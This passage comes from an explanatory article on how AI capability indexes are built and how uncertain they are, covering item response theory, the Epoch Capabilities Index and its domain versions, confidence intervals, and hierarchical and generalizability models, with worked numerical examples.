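Evaluators can also choose the weights themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six indexes for professional fields, including law, finance, healthcare and engineering. The weights reflect how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks, based on a classification of work activities like O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Two of the indexes look like this:

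| Component | Benchmark | Legal | Finance and accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | AA-Omniscience | 30% | 25% |
| Multi-step office work | AA-Briefcase | 25% | 30% |
| Reasoning | HLE-Diamond | 15% | 15% |
| Not making things up | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 15% |
| Long documents | GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% |
| Using business software | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 10% |

These are composites, like the invented score for paralegal work, so the components don't have to correlate. The weights are public, so a law firm that disagrees with them can calculate its own version.

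However, a rare task can matter more than a common one. A lawyer may rarely see a model invent a case, but one invented case in a court filing can do more damage than many clumsy summaries.

The published weights also don't show how much each component affects the ranking, because that depends on how widely the models' scores vary on each one. If leading models differ by 5 points on legal knowledge, which has a weight of 30%, and by 60 points on business software, which has a weight of 5%, legal knowledge moves the legal index by 1.5 points and business software moves it by 3.

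The two indexes also use the same five benchmarks. The knowledge questions differ by field, but if the other components use the same items in both, 65% of each index is identical. A model that does well on one will then tend to do well on the other, whether or not skill in law and skill in finance are correlated.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

None of these methods gives a model credit for taking harder tests. Item response theory does, because it estimates difficulty as well as ability. Epoch AI uses the same kind of curve as Desai and colleagues, but fits it to whole benchmarks and adds a slope:

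$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $a$ sets how quickly scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

Suppose three tests have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and all have a slope of 1. Model X has an ability of 1 and takes the two easier tests. Model Y has an ability of 1.5 and takes the two harder ones.

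| | Difficulty | Model X ($C=1$) | Model Y ($C=1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | −1 | 0.88 | not taken |
| Test 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Test 3 | 1 | not taken | 0.62 |
| Plain mean | | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The plain mean ranks Model X first, although Model Y is more capable and did better on the only test they both took. If both had taken all three tests, the means would have been 0.70 for X and 0.79 for Y.

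To recover the abilities, rearrange the curve. With a slope of 1, a score of $p$ implies that

$$C = D + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Model X's score of 0.88 on Test 1 gives a fitted ability of −1 + 1.99, or about 1. Model Y's score of 0.62 on Test 3 gives 1 + 0.49, or about 1.5. These abilities put the models in the right order.

This calculation takes the difficulties as known, but they can also be estimated from the scores. Model X's results imply that Test 2 is one unit harder than Test 1, and Model Y's imply that Test 3 is one unit harder than Test 2. Setting Test 2's difficulty to zero then determines all the other values. This works only because both models took Test 2. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether Model Y scored lower because it was weaker or because its tests were harder. Real scores are noisy and real slopes are unknown, so a reliable fit needs many models with overlapping sets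 of tests.

When every system takes the same items, fitting an item response model adds little to the plain scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) fitted one to the results of 134 systems on 468 items of SWE-bench Verified, and the resulting ability estimates had a correlation of 0.971 with the plain scores.

The same analysis found that an item's slope depends on which systems are compared. The ten best systems all solved 285 of the benchmark's 500 items and all failed another 51, so only 164 items separated them. The items that no longer separated the top ten had a higher average slope, 2.52 compared with 1.82, because they still distinguish recent systems from those of 2023. An item with a steep slope in a fit that covers several years therefore may not help compare the current leaders.

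An item response model can also mislead when developers leave out bad scores, because it treats the absence of a score as uninformative. It can mislead, too, when the tests measure different abilities, because it assumes they all measure one. If Test 1 were about calculation and Test 3 about proofs, Model X's good result on Test 1 would be weak evidence of how it would do on Test 3, whatever the curve predicted.

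### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI introduced the method in 2025 with researchers from Google DeepMind and now publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The original version fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch now fixes the zero point and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 0 therefore has no special meaning, and a model with 160 isn't "twice as capable" as one with 80.

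Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope.

| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models well if they are close to its difficulty, while WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a wider range.

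In 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the model, which produces a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says one reason for the change was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. An AI model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, the range where the curve is steep enough for a score to be informative.

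Because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks jointly, a model's index can change when others are added. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon were tied at 166. Anyone who quotes an index value should therefore give its date, and should take both sides of a comparison from the same edition. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174, for Claude Fable 5.2.

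Epoch AI fits benchmark totals instead of individual answers, which lets it include benchmarks whose item-level results are not public. But this also makes the weights depend on how items are grouped into benchmarks. Epoch points out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the questions and answers would be the same. Epoch also thinks the fit overestimates the difficulty of very new benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

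A single number also leaves out differences in what models are good at, such as "Claudiness", a pattern of strengths and weaknesses found in Claude models. In the 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its index score predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images.

### ECI scores for single domains

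Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the index produces a separate score for mathematics (Math-ECI) or software engineering (SWE-ECI):

1. Take the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general fit and keep them fixed.
2. For each model, find the ability that best predicts its scores on the domain's benchmarks alone. A model needs at least two of them.
3. Rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
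4. To get an interval, draw a plausible set of difficulties and slopes from the general fit, resample the model's domain results with replacement, and fit its ability again. Epoch typically does this 10,000 times, with ten resamples for each of 1,000 draws, and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

Requiring at least two benchmarks is a low minimum, because resampling two results can produce only three different sets: both results, the first twice, or the second twice.

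If a model has a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, its results on mathematics benchmarks are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, for example, its expected score would be 62% instead of 50%. The general score already includes the mathematics results, so the model's level on everything else is probably a little below 155.

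Domain scores such as SWE-ECI and Math-ECI measure a model against other AI models, not against people. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had a higher SWE-ECI than general ECI, and that their Math-ECI tended to be lower. Most generations of Claude were therefore better at software engineering than other models of the same general level. They weren't necessarily closer to the best human programmers than to the best human mathematicians, because a benchmark's difficulty reflects how hard AI models find it.

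For a similar reason, domain scores can't show whether mathematics or software engineering has improved faster. Suppose models with a general ECI of 130 typically get 50% on one mathematics benchmark, and models with 150 get 50% on a harder one. The general fit gives the two benchmarks difficulties of about 130 and 150, however much harder the second one's mathematics is. Epoch calculates Math-ECI from those difficulties, so a typical model gets roughly its general ECI back. The same happens in software engineering, so the averages in both domains must rise at the pace of the general index, even if one field has advanced much faster.

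The scores still show changes relative to other models, such as a sudden jump by one model in mathematics, or a family of models moving from behind to ahead in a domain. Readers can also use them to compare models within a domain, as in the earlier example of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In Lee's figures, Astra's general ECI was 166, so its mathematics score was 4 points above its general level and its software engineering score was 2 points below.

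The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI couldn't just use a subset of it. It added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general pool, refitted the whole collection with the older least-squares method, and then followed the usual steps for a domain. Some models have a Cyber-ECI but no general ECI because they were scored on enough cybersecurity benchmarks but too few others. The two scores come from different fits, so small gaps between them mean less than they would for mathematics.

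Combining many benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a score covers the whole domain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) presented the first Cyber-ECI, which combined about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them tested whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Attackers also have to find weaknesses, and no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models do that in source code. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch took this as evidence of a large advance in building exploits, and used other evidence, such as companies' bug reports, to judge the model's skill at finding weaknesses.

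Epoch also had to decide what counts as a perfect score. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow the required attack, so Epoch set the ceiling at 65%. A raw score of 52% then counts as 80%. Without this correction, the curve would treat impossible items as ones that a better model would solve. Epoch found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. Such a check is useful to report whenever a score depends on an estimate like this.

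### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index from one ability to four and added groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score close to chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can reproduce both patterns.

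In the extended version, each benchmark depends on the four abilities in different proportions, which the model estimates from the scores. The researchers named each ability based on the benchmarks that depend on it most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). In the domain versions of the ECI, by contrast, Epoch decides beforehand which benchmarks belong together.

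Estimating four abilities takes far more data than estimating one, and only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. At first, repeated runs of the same analysis settled on different sets of abilities. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that a new model will probably improve on its predecessor. Four of the ten final runs still placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic capabilities.

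The extra assumptions can also substitute for missing test results. No leading model had been tested on the benchmarks that best define legacy QA since about mid-2024, so a new model's position on that scale comes mostly from the assumption about predecessors. Four scores are more useful than one to someone choosing a model for a particular job, but only if they know which scores are based on actual test results.

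### Are the units comparable?

The size of a 5-point difference in ECI depends on the S-shaped curve used to relate ability to benchmark scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve places scores of 50%, 73% and 88% at equal distances on the ability scale. If ability instead rose in a straight line with the score, the step from 50% to 73% would be about one and a half times as large as that from 73% to 88%.

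The data give little reason to prefer an S-curve to a straight line. When Epoch AI replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was about equally good, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the S-curve.

The essay also objects to using the same shape of curve for every benchmark, since chess puzzles and science questions may relate to ability in different ways. People also design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks spread models further apart, or test more of what the latest models are good at, progress can seem to speed up only because the tests changed.

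Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because whether the two rises are equally impressive depends on the curve.

Rankings are much less sensitive to the choice of curve. The essay accepts that a model with higher scores is probably more capable, and it reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI values and their ranks, so a different curve would keep most of the order. The order can still depend on the mix of benchmarks. For example, adding several hard proof benchmarks to a mathematics pool will move models that are good at proofs up the ranking.

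So a fitted score can support "Model A is better than Model B at these tasks" more easily than "the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C". For claims about the size of a gap, it helps to convert the gap back into expected benchmark scores. In the earlier table, a rise from 145 to 150 corresponds to gains of 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI, and a reader can judge how much those gains matter.

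### Strength in one part, failure in another

A model that scores 90%, 90%, 90% and 10% on four parts of a domain has the same 70% average as a model that scores 70% on each. Similarly, the legal index of Artificial Analysis stays the same if an update raises a model's score for legal knowledge by 20 points and lowers its score for not making things up by 40, because the first change adds 6 points to the index and the second subtracts 6.

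Good results on a frequent task can also hide failures on a rare one. Reynolds constructs an example in which a law firm tests an AI assistant on two types of request. After lawyers review its memos, 1 of 200 on termination clauses still has a serious defect, as do 18 of 200 on reasonable notice. The firm will accept a defect rate of up to 3%. If 90% of its requests concerned termination clauses, the combined rate would be only 1.35%, and the assistant would seem acceptable for both types of work. Reynolds instead tests equal numbers of each type and judges them separately. He also treats any citation that can't be traced to a real source as a failure that good work elsewhere cannot offset.

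The mean is a fair way to compare the two models if the four parts of the domain come up equally often and every failure is equally serious. Both models then solve 70% of the tasks, and the user has no reason to prefer either. The uneven model is better for a user who can send the fourth kind of task elsewhere. The mean is misleading when one kind of failure is more serious than the others, or when a single job needs all four skills.

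Some alternatives penalise unevenness. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives 52% for the uneven model and 70% for the even one. But it falls to zero if any score is zero, so one very hard benchmark can make the other three scores irrelevant. Taking the lowest score has a similar flaw, because that score often comes from the hardest test rather than the model's worst skill. Setting a minimum for each part before anyone sees the results avoids both problems.

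An item response model with a single ability still lets a very good result on one benchmark make up for a bad one on another. The four-ability index also lets strong skills compensate for weak ones within a benchmark. The calculation for a version that requires all of a benchmark's skills at once never converged. Fitted item response models do make failures easier to spot, because an evaluator can list the benchmarks on which an AI model did much worse than its estimated ability predicts. Publishing that list beside the domain score would show readers where the score is too generous.

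### Item-level changes behind a stable mean

A mean can also stay the same while the model's answers to individual questions change a lot. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions. They tested eight models on samples of questions from four benchmarks and ran each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without.

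Overall accuracy usually changed little. Across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, Reynolds calculates a median net change of 0.68 percentage points. The median absolute change per item was 6.78 points. Some questions became harder and others easier, and the changes mostly cancelled out.

The 6.8 points appear to include sampling noise, since even 20 runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model gets a question right. In Zhang and colleagues' noise-corrected figures, the median is about 4 points, still around six times the net change. The losses were also concentrated in certain questions. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall but an average of 26.2 on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The affected questions differed from model to model, so an evaluator couldn't fix the problem by deleting a few questions.

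These models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning reduced the effect somewhat. People also don't normally put thousands of nonsense words before a question, though the effect persisted with random web pages.

The mean still accurately measures the share of problems a model solves when an update changes which ones it gets right. If 40 of 500 problems go from right to wrong and another 40 go from wrong to right, the share is the same. But the change matters to a company that has built a product around particular tasks, because an update with an identical domain score could break 8% of them.

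To catch such changes, an evaluator can report the average absolute change per item and the average loss among the worst-affected tenth. Reynolds points out that these measures still miss persistent failures. If a model fails the same ten questions before and after an update, every measure of change is zero for those questions. To find them, an evaluator needs the item-level results, or at least a breakdown detailed enough to show which kinds of problem the model keeps getting wrong.

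## Calculating the uncertainty of a domain score

Model A's domain score of 70% would probably have been a little different if someone had run the model again, written other items of the same kind or picked other mathematics benchmarks. An interval such as 70 ± 2.0 shows how much the score might vary, but it covers only the sources of variation included in the calculation. People usually report a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repetitions.

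### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues address the first two sources of variation by calculating separate intervals for benchmark accuracy (on the benchmark's own items) and generalised accuracy (on all similar items).

A model's answers vary from run to run, so it has some probability $p_i$ of getting item $i$ right. Suppose an evaluator runs each of $n$ items $k$ times. For benchmark accuracy, only the variation between runs matters, and the variance of the estimate is $W/(nk)$, where $W$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. For generalised accuracy, the items are themselves a sample, which adds a second term:

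$$\frac{V}{n} + \frac{W}{nk}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of $p_i$ between items. More runs shrink the second term but leave the first alone.

For example, suppose a model always gets the same 60% of a 500-item benchmark right, always gets another 20% wrong, and has an even chance on each item in the remaining 20%. Then $W$ is 0.05 and $V$ is 0.16.

| | One run per item | Ten runs per item |
|---|---|---|
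| Benchmark accuracy | 70 ± 2.0 | 70 ± 0.6 |
| Generalised accuracy | 70 ± 4.0 | 70 ± 3.6 |

Even with unlimited runs, the lower interval would stay at ± 3.5. Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of the item scores by $\sqrt{n}$, which gives the ± 4.0. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, says this method is valid for generalised accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

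NIST also notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The summary names no pairs, but suppose a second model scores 68% on the same 500 items, also over ten runs with the same variation between runs. The gap on these items is 2.0 ± 0.9, so the first model is better at this benchmark. But if the gap between the two models' chances of answering correctly varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 30 points, the gap in generalised accuracy is 2.0 ± 2.8. The second model could easily score higher on another 500 items of the same kind.

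Knowing $V$ and $W$ also helps an evaluator decide whether to spend money on repeated runs or new questions. Models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, word problems about tables and judgements of whether an argument is valid. NIST found that the models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their results varied more between table questions. Repeated runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, while new questions would reduce it more on the table task.

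### Estimating generalised accuracy with a mixed model

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model. A simple version looks like the item response models used for domain scores:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \theta_m - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

In the new part, on the right, the analyst treats the difficulties $b_i$ as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread, $\sigma$. Statisticians call this a random effect. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a psychological study, explains that researchers usually want to draw conclusions about all syllogisms, so they treat the ones they tested as a sample. The abilities $\theta_m$ are fixed effects, because the evaluator wants to know about these particular models. A statistical model with both kinds of effect is called "mixed".

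To get generalised accuracy, the analyst averages the probability of a correct answer over the whole distribution of difficulty. With an ability of 1 and a $\sigma$ of 2, a model has a 73% chance of answering an item of average difficulty correctly, but its generalised accuracy is about 65%, because its chance falls more on harder items than it rises on easier ones.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA Diamond, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, though the fitted model provides some ways to check them.

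The fit also showed that GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for these models than its physics and biology questions. Generalised accuracy on GPQA Diamond therefore applies to science questions with the same mix of subjects, and would be lower for a mix with more chemistry.

### Benchmarks as a sample from the domain

The same reasoning applies at the domain level, with benchmarks in place of items. Model A scored 82, 74, 66 and 58 on its four mathematics benchmarks, each with 500 items and one run per item.

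If the four benchmarks are the whole domain, the only uncertainty comes from the runs and the items. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, and the standard error of their average is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18 + 0.74\times0.26 + 0.66\times0.34 + 0.58\times0.42}{500}} = 0.010,$$

or 1.0 point. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 70 ± 2.0.

If the benchmarks are a sample from a larger population of mathematics benchmarks, the uncertainty depends on the spread between their scores. The four scores have a standard deviation of 10.3 points, so their average has a standard error of $10.3/\sqrt{4} = 5.2$. The multiplier is larger, at 3.18, because four scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. The result is 70 ± 16.4.

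| Treatment of the benchmarks | Model A |
|---|---|
| The whole domain | 70 ± 2.0 |
| A sample of four, 500 items each | 70 ± 16.4 |
| A sample of four, 5,000 items each | 70 ± 16.1 |
| A sample of 16 with the same spread | 70 ± 5.5 |

Ten times as many items would cut the first interval to ± 0.6 but would hardly change the second, since nearly all of the spread is between benchmarks. Going from four benchmarks to sixteen would cut the second interval to a third of its width.

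Psychologists met this problem when they tested people with words. A researcher might find that participants recognise twenty nouns faster than twenty verbs, and conclude that people recognise nouns faster than verbs in general. This analysis treats the participants as a sample but the words as the whole language, so the result may depend on which words the researcher chose. Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that such tests can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

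Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how the choice of sample affects uncertainty on a real benchmark. They used the answers of 15 models to 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with every question asked in 100 different wordings. When they treated each combination of question and wording as a separate observation, they had 570,000 observations per model, and their tests separated the models clearly. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals for the models' ranks overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses.

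The wording of the questions mattered much less. When Neuhof and Benjamini used the 100 wordings as the sample, the models separated almost as clearly as in the first analysis, and a random subset of 57 wordings gave consistent results. An evaluator who tested only sensitivity to prompts could have concluded that the ranking was reliable.

### Why the ranking is firmer than the level

If we treat Model B's four scores (76, 71, 59 and 54) as a sample, its domain score is 65 ± 16.3. This interval overlaps most of Model A's, so a reader might conclude that the two models can't be told apart.

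That would be a mistake, because both models took the same benchmarks. Benchmark 4 is hard for both and Benchmark 1 is easy for both. Model A's leads are 6, 3, 7 and 4 points, with a standard deviation of only 1.8, so the average lead is

$$5.0 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{1.83}{\sqrt{4}} = 5.0 \pm 2.9.$$

If the two models had been tested on different benchmarks with the same spread, the interval would have been about 5.0 ± 17.8. The data can therefore support a claim that Model A is better than Model B even when Model A's level in the domain is very uncertain.

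More items could also narrow this interval, although they did little to narrow the one for the level. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, sampling 500 items would alone make Model A's lead vary by about 2.9 points between benchmarks, which is more than it actually varies. Chance in which items were sampled may therefore explain all of the variation in the lead.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) has been a standard guide to such comparisons in machine learning for twenty years. It points out that the sample size is the number of data sets, however many examples each contains. But Demšar distrusts the paired t-test, the calculation above. With fewer than about 30 data sets, the test requires the differences to be normally distributed, and a small sample can't reliably show whether they are. A single odd benchmark can also distort both the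 average and the interval.

Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. It doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, but with four benchmarks it can't give a result that is significant at the 5% level. If the models were equally good, each of the 16 patterns of wins and losses would be equally likely. One model wins on all four benchmarks in two of those patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 12.5%. An evaluator needs at least six benchmarks to get below 5%. Model A's lead of 5.0 ± 2.9 is therefore good evidence only if the gaps on other mathematics benchmarks are roughly normal and similar to these four.

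He also warns against counting only the benchmarks on which the difference is significant. If one algorithm beats another on every one of 1,000 independent data sets, luck is not a plausible explanation, even if none of the individual differences is significant. Model A's 3-point lead on Benchmark 2 could easily be chance, but it still belongs in the calculation.

### How many benchmarks, and how many items

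Generalizability theory estimates the effects of several sources of variation at once. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan developed it in another in 2001. The analyst specifies the object of measurement, such as an AI model, and the conditions that could have been different, such as items and benchmarks. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each.

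Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 benchmarks of AI agents. They measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Their full equation has terms for scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Without those, the reliability of a ranking based on $n_b$ benchmarks with $n_i$ items each is

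$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{BM}^2}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_b n_i}}.$$

The variance $\sigma_M^2$ measures differences between models that persist across benchmarks, $\sigma_{BM}^2$ measures how much particular models do better or worse on particular benchmarks, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the noise from individual items. For a fixed total of $n_b n_i$ items, the last term stays the same however the evaluator divides them, but the middle term falls as the number of benchmarks grows. So it is better to spread the items over more benchmarks, as long as the extra benchmarks are equally informative and cost nothing to set up.

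This formula leaves out benchmark difficulty because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score without changing their ranking. To measure the reliability of a score, the analyst has to add the variance in difficulty to the denominator. That added variance makes Model A's level much less certain than its lead. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all their benchmarks.

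For nine of the benchmarks, they estimated that a ranking from a single benchmark would have a reliability of about 0.44, and that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine would raise it to 0.75. Running everything cost more than $47,000, but a more even allocation would be about as reliable for $19,000. Unlimited extra tasks on any single benchmark would raise its reliability by at most 0.10, because each had results from only two or three scaffolds. For example, reliability on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

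These nine benchmarks range from customer service to competitive programming, so models' results probably vary more across them than they would across mathematics benchmarks. An evaluator who pools benchmarks from a single domain should expect to gain less from adding benchmarks.

Reliability also depends on what is being ranked. Hardy and colleagues found reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 when they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 when they ranked the underlying models. A customer buying a finished product can rely on the first range, but claims about the model itself have to be based on the second.

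### Hierarchical models

Benchmarks in a collection can vary widely in size, with 50 items in one and 5,000 in another. A hierarchical model can handle this because it estimates every level at once: runs within items, items within benchmarks and benchmarks within domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a method and software for doing so. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

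The central idea is partial pooling, which moves each benchmark's estimate towards its domain average, and moves it further when the benchmark has few items. Suppose Model A, whose domain average is 70%, gets 90% on a fifth mathematics benchmark of only 20 items. The standard error is about 7 points and the spread between benchmarks is about 10 points, so the pooled estimate is about 84%, nearly a third of the way from 90% to 70%. The 82% on Benchmark 1, which has 500 items, would move by only about 0.3 points.

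In one example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. It got 47% of the coding items and 84% of the reasoning items right. The average over all items is about 78%, closer to the reasoning score because there are more reasoning items. The hierarchical model gives an overall estimate halfway between the two domain scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

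That interval depends heavily on the prior, the analyst's assumption about plausible values before seeing the data, because two domains give almost no information about how much domains vary in general. Under the prior in this example, the standard deviation between domains is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 log-odds, yet the two domains are about 1.8 log-odds apart. With so few domains, an evaluator should try several priors and report how much the interval changes.

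Luettgau and colleagues also suggest comparing two models by whether their intervals overlap, and they call a partial overlap inconclusive. By that rule, the comparison between Model A (70 ± 16.4) and Model B (65 ± 16.3) would be inconclusive, although Model A's lead is 5.0 ± 2.9, an interval that excludes zero. An interval for the difference, calculated from the fitted model, is a better basis for comparison.

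The cluster bootstrap is a simpler way to account for structure. The evaluator repeatedly draws whole benchmarks at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. Researchers who estimate time horizons resample whole families of tasks in a similar way. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, compared the cluster bootstrap with a hierarchical model and two methods that ignore structure. The two methods that ignore structure gave biased estimates that could make models look different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data, while the hierarchical model's were the most stable on a benchmark for agents. Hierarchical models are still largely absent from AI evaluation, according to the paper.

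### Benchmarks are not drawn at random

Calculations that treat benchmarks as a sample assume random, independent draws from the domain. In practice, evaluators use the benchmarks that exist, which often share items and tend to require answers that a program can grade. The estimate of 70 ± 16.4 therefore applies at best to benchmarks like the ones people build, which cover only part of mathematics.

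A fault that all the benchmarks share also doesn't affect the spread between their scores, so the formula misses it. Suppose the sixteen benchmarks that gave 70 ± 5.5 have a common answer format that shifts all of Model A's scores up or down by the same amount, typically 4 points. The standard error of the average is then $\sqrt{2.6^2 + 4^2}$, or 4.8 points, so the interval should be closer to ± 10, but the formula would still give ± 5.5.

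Related benchmarks also reduce the effective sample size. If two of them come from the same authors or share items, a cautious evaluator can average their scores and count the average as one benchmark. For Models A and B, the result depends on how many independent sources the four benchmarks have.

| Independent sources | Model A's lead |
|---|---|
| Four | 5.0 ± 2.9 |
| Three (Benchmarks 1 and 2 related) | 5.2 ± 4.0 |
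| Two (1 and 2 related, 3 and 4 related) | 5.0 ± 6.4 |

If the benchmarks come from two sources, the same scores no longer show a lead distinguishable from zero. An evaluator should therefore check where the benchmarks came from before calculating the interval.

In one respect, ± 16.4 may be too wide. The evaluator deliberately chose four benchmarks that run from school to graduate level, so much of the spread in their scores is by design. If the claim specified how much of the domain each level makes up, differences in difficulty between levels would no longer count as sampling error. But calculating this fairer interval would require at least two benchmarks per level, to measure how much scores vary within a level.

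In a similar argument in psychology, Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues replied to Clark that experimenters don't always choose their words at random either (summarised in Schuurman, 2011). They often match the words across conditions, which removes much of the bias that worried Clark. Running two models on the same benchmarks has a similar effect, since anything that raises or lowers both scores equally drops out of the difference. A fault that favours one model remains, such as a format that suits Model A or items that only its developer trained on.

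Without random sampling, the best-supported claim is that Model A scores 70 ± 2.0 on items like those in these four benchmarks. The evaluator can add that Model A leads Model B by 5.0 ± 2.9 across benchmarks of this kind, provided the four have separate origins and no fault favours one model. The ± 16.4 is still worth publishing as a rough indication of how much Model A's score depends on the choice of benchmarks, but not as a 95% confidence interval for its true ability in mathematics.

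## Testing the claim on benchmarks and tasks left out

Model A's average lead of 5.0 ± 2.9 points over Model B also implies a prediction about any single new benchmark. If the lead varies across other mathematics benchmarks as it does across these four, then on a fifth it should be

$$5.0 \pm 3.18 \times 1.83 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} = 5.0 \pm 6.5.$$

A one-point win for Model B on the fifth benchmark would therefore be consistent with the claim, but a five-point win would not. After a five-point win, the evaluator would have to find out whether the claim was wrong or the new benchmark was flawed.

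This is a small example of a held-out test, in which an evaluator leaves a benchmark or task out of the analysis and then predicts the result. Domain-level claims need this test because they cover tasks that were not in the original analysis. With scores from more models, an evaluator can also check whether grouping benchmarks under "mathematics" improves the predictions.

### Leaving out a whole benchmark

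Suppose thirty other models have taken the four mathematics benchmarks and several from other domains. To test how well the other mathematics benchmarks predict Benchmark 2, the evaluator can:

1. Remove Benchmark 2 from the scores used as predictors, and set aside six of the thirty models.
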